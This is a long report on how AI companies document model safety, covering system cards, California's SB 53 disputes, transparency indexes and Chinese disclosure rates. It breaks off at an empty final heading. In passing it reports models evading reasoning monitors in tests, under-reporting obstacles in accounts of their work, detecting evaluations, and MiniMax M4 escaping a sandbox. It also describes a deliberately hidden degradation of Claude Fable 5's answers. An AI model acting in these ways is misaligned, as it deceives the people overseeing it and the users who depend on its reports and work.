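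The threshold lets companies tell before training starts whether the law will apply, because they know roughly how much computing power they plan to use. A test based on capabilities would be closer to the actual risk, but a company might not know the result until just before launch, when the report is already due. Either test is harder for outsiders to apply. Anthropic's figures surprised people who follow the subject closely, and a member of the public who sees no transparency report can't easily tell whether the company is breaking the law or is exempt.

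By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. It has to consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers. The department can only make recommendations, so any change needs a new law.

The EU's lower threshold covers more models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for example, is below the American threshold but five times the European one. Its developer would have to assess systemic risk and, if it had signed the Code, report to the AI Office. Europeans might still see only a summary, and Californians would have no right to any documentation.

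### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53, which had taken effect the month before. The complaint was about the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, rather than a late report. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required protections against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

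OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It read its framework as requiring those protections only when a model had both High cybersecurity capability and the ability to act autonomously over long periods, which its tests had not found in GPT-5.3-Codex. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

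The dispute matters because SB 53 allows fines for a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. Before the law, a company could interpret its framework as it liked. The company still writes the framework, though, and an ambiguous sentence gives it a defence. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore change its framework, release a model under the new framework and explain the change up to a month later.

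In September 2026, the Midas Project complained about two more OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, this time because risk tiers were missing. The complaint raises the question of what SB 53 means by a summary of "results". A tier is a company's conclusion about how dangerous a model is, and without it readers may not be able to tell which safeguards the framework requires, so it could be seen as the most important result. But the law makes tiered thresholds optional and doesn't list tiers among the required contents of a report, so a company could argue that describing the test results is enough.

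Neither complaint can lead to a fine unless the attorney general sues. Outsiders may also find it hard to track these complaints. From January 2027, California must publish anonymised, aggregated yearly reports on safety incidents and employee disclosures, but the law doesn't require the state to list companies that published late or incomplete transparency reports.

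## Partial reports, addenda and very long reports, late 2025 to 2026

By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI were all publishing safety reports for their main new models. Critics had less reason to complain about missing reports and began to examine what the published ones covered. Coverage of OpenAI's most expensive models was a problem.

### The Pro models

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its reasoning models to people who will pay more and wait longer for a better answer. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 describes GPT-5 Thinking Pro as the ordinary GPT-5 Thinking model with a setting that uses *parallel test-time compute*. Typically, this means running the model several times on the same question and then selecting the best answer. The extra computing power goes into answering, not training, so the underlying model stays the same.

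OpenAI launched o3-pro on 10 June 2025. In its release notes, OpenAI reported that expert reviewers preferred o3-pro to o3 in every category they tested. It also gave results from a reliability test in which a model must answer a question correctly in all four attempts. It published no new safety results, explaining in one sentence that o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3" and that readers could find the safety details in the o3 card.

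A good argument supports that sentence. o3 and o3-pro have the same knowledge and the same refusal training. Anyone with access to o3 could also roughly imitate o3-pro by asking a question many times and keeping the best answer. If OpenAI has shown that o3 is safe even against people who do this, it has more or less shown that o3-pro is safe too.

But this works only if the tests of the ordinary model allowed for repeated attempts. Suppose a model completes a hazardous laboratory task in 20% of its attempts. If the attempts were independent and the selection step always recognised a correct answer, a system using eight attempts would succeed about 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). Real systems gain less, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and the selection step sometimes picks a wrong answer. Even so, a model that stays below a danger threshold on single attempts could exceed it with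 the Pro setting.

Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, objected that a system card, as its name implies, is supposed to cover more than the underlying model. He thought that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment of o3-pro because its staff had more urgent work, it should have said so. Zvi Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro on the test result charts, since its scores were presumably different.

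OpenAI's GPT-5 card partly answered these objections. OpenAI called the ordinary model's safety results "strong proxies" for the Pro version and did not repeat most of the tests. It did repeat the biology tests, because parallel compute can raise scores and GPT-5 Thinking was already near the High threshold for biology. Retesting where the margin is small is a sensible rule, and it would have been easy to apply to later models.

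#### An accidental test of GPT-5.2 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Its notice of the accompanying card, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), named two models, Instant and Thinking, but not Pro. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. It published capability scores for both models but a system card only for Thinking. Six days later it retired GPT-5.1 Pro and moved that model's users' existing conversations to GPT-5.4 Pro, so some people got the new model without choosing it.

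Two outside safety researchers discovered the gap by accident while evaluating Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. They wanted comparison scores for GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, but Claude Opus 4.6, which was running the job, called GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake and spent $6,000. The scores were noticeably higher than the researchers expected. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro got 78.3% without tools, comparable to Opus 4.6 with tools. The researchers looked for an official safety result to check the scores against and couldn't find one.

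They estimated that for about two months, until Opus 4.6 came out in February, GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best public model on at least some biology tasks that could also help an attacker. They considered a catastrophe highly unlikely, largely because OpenAI's filters against weapons-related requests still applied. They were more worried that outsiders would misjudge how fast the risks were growing.

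The two had also written that nobody seemed to have noticed the problem before. After readers pointed them to the arguments over o3-pro and GPT-5, they corrected their account and accepted that Pro models are probably the Thinking models with extra machinery around them. They kept their main recommendation, that a team of one to three people should test such models soon after release.

The correction weakens their complaint but doesn't fully answer it. GPT-5.2 Pro was probably a stronger way of running a tested model, but OpenAI had published nothing about how much stronger it was in biology, the one field where it had thought GPT-5 Pro worth testing separately. OpenAI may have run the tests without publishing the results. Outsiders can't fully reproduce a Pro model themselves, because the API hides the model's full reasoning from any system they build to choose among its answers.

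By the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI had written the exception into its card as a general policy. It tests the Pro version separately when the extra computing power could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. OpenAI decides when that applies, much as it decides when it has "substantially modified" a model under California law.

### Cards that depend on other cards

In 2025 OpenAI wrote cards or addenda for some of its smaller releases but not for others, such as GPT-4.1. By autumn 2026 it was writing safety documents even for monthly updates and collecting them on a dedicated site, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*. In October alone it added four for variants of GPT-6:

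- on 7 October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for that month's update of two cheaper models;
- on 26 October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra;
- an addendum for an update of GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October;
- on 30 October, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model specialised in biology and chemistry.

These addenda are a big improvement on the treatment of GPT-4o, which OpenAI retrained repeatedly with only a release note. The 29 October addendum has the same date as OpenAI's note about shorter, less flattering answers in ChatGPT, and probably covers the same update. The Rosalind addendum includes biological and chemical risk tests of that model specifically. In 2025, Kevin Bankston worried that Google might leave specialised versions like this undocumented.

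OpenAI also now keeps change logs, whereas xAI silently deleted the name of an outside tester from its Grok 4 card in 2025. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model, and had logged six changes by the end of the month. One entry records that it removed a confusing chart. Later, on 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set the test up wrongly. The log entry doesn't give the old scores, so readers who relied on them in the 19 days before the correction can't tell from the log how wrong they were.

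Addenda leave readers to assemble the full account themselves. A company that wanted to know in early November how OpenAI protects GPT-6 Luna against misuse would start with an appendix that OpenAI added to the Astra card on 22 September. There it would learn that OpenAI treats Luna as High risk for both cybersecurity and biology. Luna scored 49.1% on a virology troubleshooting test, above the High threshold of 31%. OpenAI skipped the biology tests for the more serious Critical level because Luna had scored below an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the tests for the High level.

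For the safeguards, OpenAI refers readers to the July card for the previous generation, since GPT-6 Luna has the same ones as GPT-5.6 Luna. That card, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), describes new "activation classifiers", which monitor a model while it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Its introduction says that OpenAI uses them on Sol and Terra, but doesn't mention Luna. A careful reader would conclude that GPT-6 Luna probably lacks them too, and would then have to check both October documents in case OpenAI had added them. Answering this fairly basic question therefore takes four documents, and the answer is still partly an inference.

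Scores are even harder to follow from card to card, because OpenAI keeps changing its tests and grading, and it warns that results from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. OpenAI had used past conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content once it was in use. In the July card, it said it had since changed its method so much that it could no longer fairly check the forecast, and that it would prioritize such checks in future cards. The admission is honest, but the missing check is particularly unfortunate because such forecasts are one of the few parts of a system card that later events can prove wrong.

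In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna without renaming them, but kept the July versions in Codex, its programming tool, and in its Work product. OpenAI called the two sets the August and July versions in the update's card. Anyone looking up "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore had to know which product they were using to tell which safety results applied.

#### Gemini 3.5 Flash

Google relies on cross-references much more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) covers nine topics, including training data, safety policies and known limitations, by referring readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, the older model on which it is based. For risks and mitigations, it refers them to a third card, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

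The practice is harmless for things that haven't changed, which may include the hardware. It is much less suitable for known limitations, because the new model performs very differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the web version of the card, reports that the model scored 72.1% on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 33.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind last updated the older model's card on 17 December 2025, five months before the new model's card. A list of weaknesses from that date can't include any that Google discovered or introduced afterwards, and may include some that it has fixed.

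The ordinary safety results for Gemini 3.5 Flash are also relative. Google reports a change of 3.9 percentage points from Gemini 3 Flash on its main text safety test, which it counts as an improvement, but doesn't give the actual rate of unsafe answers. Readers can't reliably work out that rate from an earlier card, because Google warns that it has since improved its tests and that the new results are not directly comparable with those in previous cards.

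To assess Gemini 3.5 Flash for dangerous capabilities, Google relied mainly on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it called its most generally capable model at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached none of the critical levels, and Google judged that Gemini 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities in the relevant areas. Google's own results make that judgment less obvious, because Gemini 3.5 Flash beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10 of the 13 comparisons that include both, among them coding, using software tools and operating a computer. Google did run extra tests for cybersecurity, where skills like these matter most, and found that Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed below the critical level. The card gives no scores for those tests, so readers cannot check the conclusion.

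### Seven pages or 319

The reports of 2026 differ enormously in length.

| Report | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | May 2026 | 7 pages |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 319 pages |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 9 July 2026 | At least 79 pages |
| GPT-6 Astra, launch version (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | More than 71 pages |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Google, because Gemini 3.5 Flash was an update to a smaller model, while the other three reports covered new flagship models. OpenAI's Astra card is probably well over 100 pages, since its section on dangerous capabilities starts on page 71 and the equivalent section for GPT-5.6 took up nearly 50 pages.

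People now cite the page counts of system cards when they argue about which AI companies are open. In July 2026 the researcher Andy Jones said the GPT-5.6 card was 77 pages long and that Gemini 3.5 had no card. His page count looks about right. The last section listed in the table of contents of OpenAI's 9 July version starts on page 79, and Jones may have counted the June preview version. He was wrong about Gemini 3.5 Flash at least, because Google had published its card in May, though that card could fairly be called thin.

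The contents have changed as well as the length. Mitchell and colleagues designed the original model card largely to show whether a system worked equally well for different groups of people. In the GPT-5.6 card, the section on bias takes up only part of page 32, and the section on dangerous capabilities and safeguards runs from there to the end of the report. This reflects what OpenAI's models can now do, but a hospital or an employer might reasonably want more of the report to cover bias.

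### One paragraph in the Fable 5 card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within hours researchers were angry about a paragraph on page 13 of its system card. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had deliberately made the model less useful for developing frontier language models, for example for building training systems or designing specialised chips. Willison (2026), who credited Jonathon Ready with highlighting the passage, quoted Anthropic's explanation that recent models could speed up their own development.

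Few people objected in the same way to Fable 5's other restrictions. Anthropic passed requests on certain topics in cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model and told the user. For requests about AI development, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model still answered but with reduced effectiveness, and Anthropic wrote that this was "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

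The policy's critics included people who disagree about much else. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's own work on an AI scientist, feared that the policy would hold back people who build AI for medical research.

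Anthropic dropped the secrecy by the next day. A spokesperson apologised, telling Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Anthropic kept the restriction, citing national security and its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing models. It said it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals.

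The system card helped here because Anthropic used it to disclose the restriction at launch, and outsiders found the disclosure within hours. Without the card, they might have needed months of testing to prove that the restriction existed, if they could prove it at all. No pledge or US law clearly required Anthropic to disclose a limit on helpfulness.

But people can't learn from a card whether a particular answer is affected. A programmer who had read all 319 pages would still not have known whether a poor suggestion was deliberately weakened or an ordinary mistake. An outside researcher measuring how well Fable 5 could do AI research would not have known either, and might have published a score that was too low. People need a notice when a restriction like this takes effect, which Anthropic already gave for cybersecurity and biology.

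The policy was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in April, after the complaints about Claude Code, that it never intentionally degraded its models. Less than seven weeks later, it released a model designed to perform worse for certain users without telling them.

Anthropic could have put the restriction in its launch announcement or in a short summary. OpenAI opened the GPT-6 Astra card with seven main points, which it also published separately. These included the bad news that Astra had become harder to monitor through its written reasoning and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors in tests designed to provoke evasion. People who would never open a report this long might still read a short summary like that.

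### The newest releases

OpenAI documented GPT-5.6 more promptly than its models of early 2025. On 26 June 2026, it gave the model to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, and published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) the same day. It promised an updated card for general release and published one on 9 July. Most people could therefore read about the model's risks before they could use it, unlike the first users of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the July card, OpenAI added that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cybersecurity activity than those for earlier models, and that this could inconvenience legitimate users.

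OpenAI promised before releasing GPT-6 Astra that the system card would include details of its safety testing at launch, and it did. On 29 September OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers, and documented them the same day in an appendix to the Astra card. Someone looking for the safety report on dots might not think to look there.

OpenAI announced its next pair of models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers both. OpenAI disclosed several unfavourable results at the start of the card. The models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. They were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. It was the first model OpenAI had released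 that met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited OpenAI with admitting the self-improvement rating "rather than dodging" and with reporting the jailbreak results plainly. The objections were now mostly about what the results meant. OpenAI found that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. This did not reassure Mowshowitz, because GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so even a complete and punctual report could make the model look better than it is.

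Google's index of cards now includes Gemini 4 Argon, whose entry Google DeepMind updated on 13 October 2026, and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, updated on 5 November. Google has not entirely abandoned its old reasoning, however. Gemini 2.0 Pro has no card, and Google's only explanation, in a footnote to the index, is that it released the model "as an experimental model only".

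## How much is documented: what the counts show

The launches of GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 show what can go wrong, but not how often reports are missing or late. Since 2023, several groups have counted or scored what developers publish. One found documentation for 99.6% of models and another for 3.6%. The figures differ mainly because the groups measured different things.

*Existence* is whether a document or test result is public. GPT-4.1, for example, had no system card. *Timing* is how long after release the document appeared. OpenAI published its deep research card about three weeks late. *Completeness* is how much of what readers need is in the document. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the dangerous-capability results. *Truth* is whether the statements are correct and describe the model people are using, which was the problem with the o1 card. A researcher can often establish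 existence with a quick search, but usually has to test the model again to check truth.

### Stanford's Transparency Index

The longest-running of these projects is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other universities began in October 2023. They scored ten companies on how many of 100 yes-or-no indicators each satisfied for its flagship model. The indicators covered the data, labour and computing power behind the model, its properties and risks, and what happened after release, including whether the company kept a change log. The average score was 37.

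The average was 58 for 14 companies in May 2024 and 40 for 13 companies in December 2025. The Stanford team concluded that transparency had improved and then declined. That may be right, but the three averages are weak evidence for it because the method changed each time.

For the first edition, the researchers searched public sources. For the second, they kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed information they had never published, covering about 17 indicators each on average. The public did learn more, but largely because the researchers had asked. For the third edition, the team rewrote many of the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The fall from 58 to 40 therefore reflects changes in the indicators and the group of companies as well as any real decline. A fair comparison would need the same companies, indicators and method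 of collecting information.

The Index measures whether documentation exists and how complete it is. Information counts if it is public when the team does its scoring, so a company gets the same credit for a report published three months late as for one published on launch day.

### The AI Transparency Atlas

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, objected that Stanford's approach depends on companies' cooperation, and used only information that anyone can find online. They began with 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and checked whether each card covered each of 11 topics in detail, only mentioned it or left it out.

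More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and performance measures. About 65% covered safety evaluation, though often not in much detail, and only about 20% covered interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. Comparing the cards was difficult because they used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information.

Mamirov and colleagues then built an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models. It searches for evidence on each item, and three language models label the evidence "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent" by majority vote. The whole exercise cost less than $3. Large developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The biggest gap was in tests for deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models together lost 148 of 200 possible points.

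xAI's 80% is surprising, because Stanford's team gave the company 14 out of 100 in the same month. The likely explanation is that the two groups were looking for different things. The Atlas gives 45 of its 100 points to safety evaluations and critical risks, and Mamirov and colleagues found that the card for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, attacks on the model and dangerous uses. Stanford's researchers gave far more weight to training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. A completeness score is therefore only as meaningful as the list behind it.

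The Atlas barely measures timing. A developer gets half a point for stating a model's release date and nothing for publishing the documentation by that date, so xAI's 42-day delay with Grok 4 would not have lowered its score. The Atlas also doesn't check whether statements are true, so a detailed but false one could still earn full marks. Majority voting reduces random errors by the three scoring models, but doesn't help much if they all misread a document in the same way. The paper is also inconsistent about the scoring scheme, describing 23 subsections but listing 36 in its table.

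### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on their safety practices, of which disclosure is only one part. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the panel found that xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai had shared more about how they assess risks. The panel also complained that companies' evaluations had weak validity and that the outside reviewers they hired were not truly independent.

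The July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), focuses less on whether documents exist. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions. The institute praised Anthropic for "industry-leading transparency" and for its tests of scheming and autonomous research. It also urged the company to reverse changes in version 3.0 of its safety framework.

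A company can therefore disclose a policy fully and still lose marks because the panel dislikes the policy. This is reasonable in a safety index, but it makes the grades a poor measure of documentation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that panel members such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell share its concerns. A less concerned panel might have given the same documents higher grades.

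The panel gets closer to the truth than the other indexes' scorers because experts can recognise an unconvincing test. But they are judging the company's account of the test, and can't tell from it whether the company tested the released model.

### The 500 most-downloaded open models

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Of the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026, 99.6% had documentation.

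| What the researchers looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words from a US government list of AI risks. They found words about information security in 288 cards, about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and about bias in 183.

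A word search is crude, because a card can mention biological weapons without reporting any test of whether the model could help make them. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections warn only that a model "may generate harmful content", without saying how anyone tested it. The count of 256 cards is therefore an upper limit on how many contain useful evidence about those weapons, and the true number is probably much lower.

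The search could also miss documents stored elsewhere. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the researchers excluded it because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. That was sensible, since someone who downloads a Qwen model would have no reason to know the policy exists.

In the same study, a model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related words its card contained. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google using more such words than Alibaba. Users evidently don't force developers to document popular models better, which fits the lack of evidence that OpenAI or xAI lost business over their missing reports in 2025.

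### SemiAnalysis and nine Chinese developers

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, published a review of 857 releases by nine Chinese developers from 2021 to 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) lists the companies as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

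This test was much stricter than a word search. According to *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, the firm counted only specific published results tied to a particular version of a model, not general promises of safety. These results could concern harmful answers, attempts to bypass restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

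| Outcome | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Safety result after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Safety result, timing unclear | 6 | 0.7% |
| Some disclosure, but no result matched to the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The groups of six and 13 are what remains after subtracting the reported figures, and their descriptions are the most likely explanation of the difference. The first three rows add up to the 31 releases, or 3.6%, in the headlines.

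Even the nine documents published on time were thin. Antipov reports that only four of them described how safely the model behaved, and only three covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats. The document for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of those dangers.

#### What counts as a release

The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, or roughly 17 a year. No company produces 17 flagship models a year, so the total presumably includes small models, specialised versions and several sizes of the same model. Including them makes a low percentage more likely. If a developer releases a model in eight sizes and publishes safety results only for the largest, it scores one out of eight on a strict count, even though the largest may carry most of the risk.

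Reasoning models are among the most capable models, yet 93% of them had no published safety results, only slightly lower than the figure for the whole sample. This suggests that minor releases are only a small part of the explanation. The rate for each company's best model in each year, or a rate weighted by the number of users, would still be helpful.

The long period also lowers the percentage, because few developers published tests for dangerous capabilities in 2021. The developer of a model released in early September 2026 had only days to publish a safety report before the count closed, so reports for some recent releases in the group of 813 may have been late rather than permanently missing.

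#### Tests that the count would miss

SemiAnalysis counted disclosure, not testing. The companies could have tested all 813 of those models privately, as both China Economic Review and Antipov acknowledge.

Some testing is compulsory. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* describes a rule that requires developers to undergo a security evaluation and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before releasing a generative AI service to the public. The results go to the regulator, much as the main report under the EU's Code of Practice goes to the AI Office. The rule also requires services to "uphold core socialist values", but a chatbot that avoids forbidden political topics may still explain how to break into a computer.

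The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, runs tests closer to those in a Western system card. It published its first in April 2024, according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter on Chinese AI. A later issue, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, reports that CAICT tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and that its tests have identified high risks. Most of the published results are anonymous, though, and neither SemiAnalysis nor a customer choosing between two models could have matched an anonymous result to a model.

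Foreign governments also test Chinese models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. CAISI publishes its own results beside the developer's, which gives readers a rare chance to check a company's claims. Z.ai had reported no results on cyber benchmarks, so there were no hacking claims to check.

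Because of these unpublished and outside tests, it would be wrong to describe 95% of the releases as untested. The finding that the developers told the public almost nothing still stands, and it matters particularly for open-weight models, because a company can add a filter to its own chatbot after a bad test result but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

#### Rules and newer practice in China

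Chinese officials are interested in frontier risks. In September 2026 TC260, a national standards committee, published a safety framework that discusses models deceiving their testers and escaping from isolated test environments. According to Antipov, the framework sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models, and developers have no general duty to test for dangerous capabilities. Chinese rules mostly cover applications, content and the behaviour of agents. Reviewers for the December 2025 AI Safety Index gave Chinese companies credit for practices these rules require, such as content labelling and incident reporting, but SemiAnalysis did not count those practices.

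Some companies have since become more open. In early December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy for managing systemic risk, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. MiniMax disclosed that its new M4 model could combine software flaws to escape a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and attack the company's own infrastructure, and it restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version. MiniMax's account is more candid than many Western cards, but two companies are too few to show that practice has changed across the industry.

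### Whether US developers do better

Nobody seems to have counted US developers' releases by the same rules. Comparing the Chinese 3.6% with the good record of recent GPT and Claude flagships would be unfair, because SemiAnalysis apparently included far more than flagships. Anyone making a similar count for OpenAI would have to decide whether each retrained GPT-4o was a release, and most of those updates had only a release note. The count would also include GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, which launched without safety results.

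The American rate would almost certainly still be much higher, at least since the autumn of 2025. In October 2026 alone, OpenAI published safety documents for four GPT-6 variants. That is nearly half as many as SemiAnalysis found that nine Chinese companies had published at launch in almost six years.

Chinese and American developers differ less in how late they publish than in whether they publish at all. Chinese developers usually publish nothing, but when they publish late, they typically take about as long as American companies have in their worse cases. Among the 16 Chinese releases with late results, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. The delay was also 42 days for Grok 4, and it was 87 days for GPT-4o.

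### Measuring documentation lag over time

SemiAnalysis is the only one of these groups to have measured timing.

| Study | Existence | Timing | Completeness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Transparency Index | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Future of Life Institute | Partly | No | Partly | Expert opinion, without new tests |
| Chae and colleagues | Yes | No | Roughly, by keywords | No |
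| SemiAnalysis | Yes | Yes | Only the topics covered | No |

Its published figures don't include yearly medians, so they can't show whether Chinese developers are getting faster. No public dataset appears to track documentation lag over time for developers in general. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents 28 cards from nine developers as trading cards, lists each model's month and the length of its documentation. A month is too imprecise to measure a delay of 22 days, and a collection of cards leaves out models that never had one.

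A median lag has a similar weakness. It covers only models that eventually got a report, so a company could improve its median by never publishing its most overdue reports. Researchers would also have to choose which document marks the end of the lag. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lag was 22 days to the first card but 34 days to the dangerous-capability results.

A better measure would be the share of all releases with safety results by a fixed day, such as launch day or day 30. Models without reports would count against the developer, and researchers could leave out models too new to have reached the deadline. Much of the data already exists for open models, because Hugging Face keeps a dated history of changes to each card. The SemiAnalysis figures allow a rough estimate for day 42. Nine releases had safety results by launch, and about half of the 16 late ones had them within 42 days, so around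 17 of 857 releases, or 2%, met that deadline. Even if all six releases with unclear timing also met it, the share would be less than 3%.

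## Whether the report must come at launch

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether reports are due by launch day, and counting how many appear by then makes sense only if they are. The UK lawmakers who wrote to Google in 2025 wanted a model to count as deployed once the public could use it, and California now requires large developers to publish by deployment. But Google and Anthropic put some of their safety evidence in documents tied to a model family or a regular schedule instead of a launch.

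In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in June 2026, Rohin Shah made the fullest argument against relying on launch-day documents. Shah leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could match people at most tasks, but stressed that the views were not Google's.

### Reasons to publish at launch

A model's faults can hurt people from the first day they can use it, and a report that comes out a month later can't help anyone decide what to do during that month. One reply is that filters and refusal training protect users, not reports, and a company can have both in place before it has written anything up. This is fair for ordinary users, few of whom read system cards, but much less convincing for a business that must decide in the first week whether to add its own filters.

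Publishing at launch also gives outsiders some proof that the company tested the model before release. When Google told Fortune (2025) that it had done so for Gemini 2.5 Pro, nobody outside the company could check. Results published on launch day must come from tests the company has already run, but if it publishes them six weeks later, it could have run the tests during those weeks.

Shah thinks published scores prove very little. If a model solves 10 of 12 hacking exercises, a reader still doesn't know how hard they were or whether the score supports the company's conclusion. Shah would prefer outside auditors who can see the questions and how the company graded the answers. This is a good argument for auditors, but it doesn't justify publishing the report late.

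A promise to publish a report later is hard to enforce, and on this point Shah's own views support the other side. Shah thinks public commitments by AI companies don't work, because a company that wants to escape one "totally will just be able to do that". Shah's example was Anthropic's safety framework, which used "commit" often in its first version and less in later ones. (Shah was speaking before February 2026, when Anthropic mostly abandoned the term.) If Shah is right, customers should give little weight to a report promised for next month and judge a company by what it has already published.

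People also pay the most attention to a model in its first days. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, said that people read model cards because they are excited about a launch, and don't read the papers that come later. Policy specialists had told Shah that they valued the detail in Google's safety reports, but most had never heard of the papers in which Google described the same tests more fully. Shah took this to mean that they didn't really need the detail. It could equally mean that people don't read evidence published separately from a launch, however good it is.

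### Reasons to publish later

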